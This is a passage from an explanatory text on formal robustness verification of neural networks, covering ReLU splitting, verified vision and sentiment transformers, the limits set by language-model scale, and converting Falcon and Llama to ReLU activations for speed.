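| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

In total, splitting on ReLUs raises the number of proofs from 22 to 235 out of 300, and splitting on the other functions too raises it only to 242. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the piecewise linear part of the network. A likely reason is that the input changes are tiny, and a smooth function is nearly straight over a short distance. Over a range of width 0.01, a ReLU's upper line can be off by 0.0025, while a plane that bounds the product of two numbers with such ranges is off by at most 0.0001. Splits on smooth functions should matter more when the input changes are larger.

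The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 are of a similar size. Ladner and colleagues describe one with two layers and one with three, both with three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which removes one of the three obstacles. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and each pixel may again change by up to 1/255.

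Liu and colleagues verified larger transformers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. Their standard models have up to six layers of width 512 and also leave out the division in normalisation. They also used TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. One word's vector may move by a distance of up to ε, and the test measures the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the answer stays the same.

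The new bounds hardly improved on the older method with one layer, but with six layers the certified ε was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The version with gradient descent did worse than the older method in one of the 1,400 tests. A larger ε is better, but it protects against swapping a word for a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within ε of the original word's, and the comparison did not measure how often this happens.

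*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests verifiers on attention networks constructed so that their robustness follows from a short proof. In the proof, softmax weights can move at most half as far as the scores, which limits how far the attention output can move. A sufficiently large margin between the classes then guarantees robustness. If a verifier cannot prove that one of these networks is robust, the fault is therefore in the verifier.

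The networks in these results are much smaller than current language models. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has at least 100,000 times as many. By a rough count, the six-layer review classifiers have nine million weights apart from their word vectors, and Llama-3.1-8B has nearly a thousand times as many. The proofs also cover only tiny changes to an image or to one word, while a useful guarantee for a language model would have to cover many different texts.

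### Bringing ReLU back for speed

Some researchers have put ReLUs back into language models, mainly to make them faster. When a hidden unit outputs exactly zero, the computer doesn't have to load or use the weights that lead from it to the next layer. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that, on average, 97% of the hidden units in the MLP layers of OPT 6.7B, a ReLU model, output zero. Skipping the weights that lead from these units reduces the computation for each token by 32%.

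To test whether ReLU lowers accuracy, the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, once with each of several activation functions. The models performed about equally well. The researchers then converted trained models to ReLU in two stages. In the first, they replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with ReLU and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens. In the second, they also put ReLUs after the normalisation layers, so that the inputs to attention and to the MLP layers contained zeros too. The table shows the average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge.

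| Model | Hidden MLP outputs that are zero | Billions of operations per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original (GELU) | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, first stage | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, second stage | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original (SwiGLU) | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, first stage | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, second stage | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

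The second stage cuts the computation by more than half and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The drop may be larger for Llama, because the nine separate scores published for the original model average 69.9%, not 68.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that part of the drop comes from the short retraining and that longer retraining would reduce it. They also propose a shifted ReLU, which raises the threshold above zero and sets up to 90% of the outputs to zero with similar accuracy.

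The conversion simplifies analysis more for Falcon than for Llama. Falcon's MLP layers become exactly piecewise linear, and only 6% of their units contribute to the local matrix for a given token. Llama's converted layers keep their gates, so they are piecewise quadratic. In both models, attention and normalisation are as nonlinear as before, and the ReLUs added in the second stage only create more boundaries between regions.

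Many zero activations do not necessarily make verification easier, because a unit that is inactive for 94% of tokens may still be unstable over the input set. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that successive tokens in a text often activate the same units, but this is an observation about typical texts, not a bound. A converted model also computes a different function from the original, so a proof about one does not carry over to the other unless we can bound the difference between their outputs.
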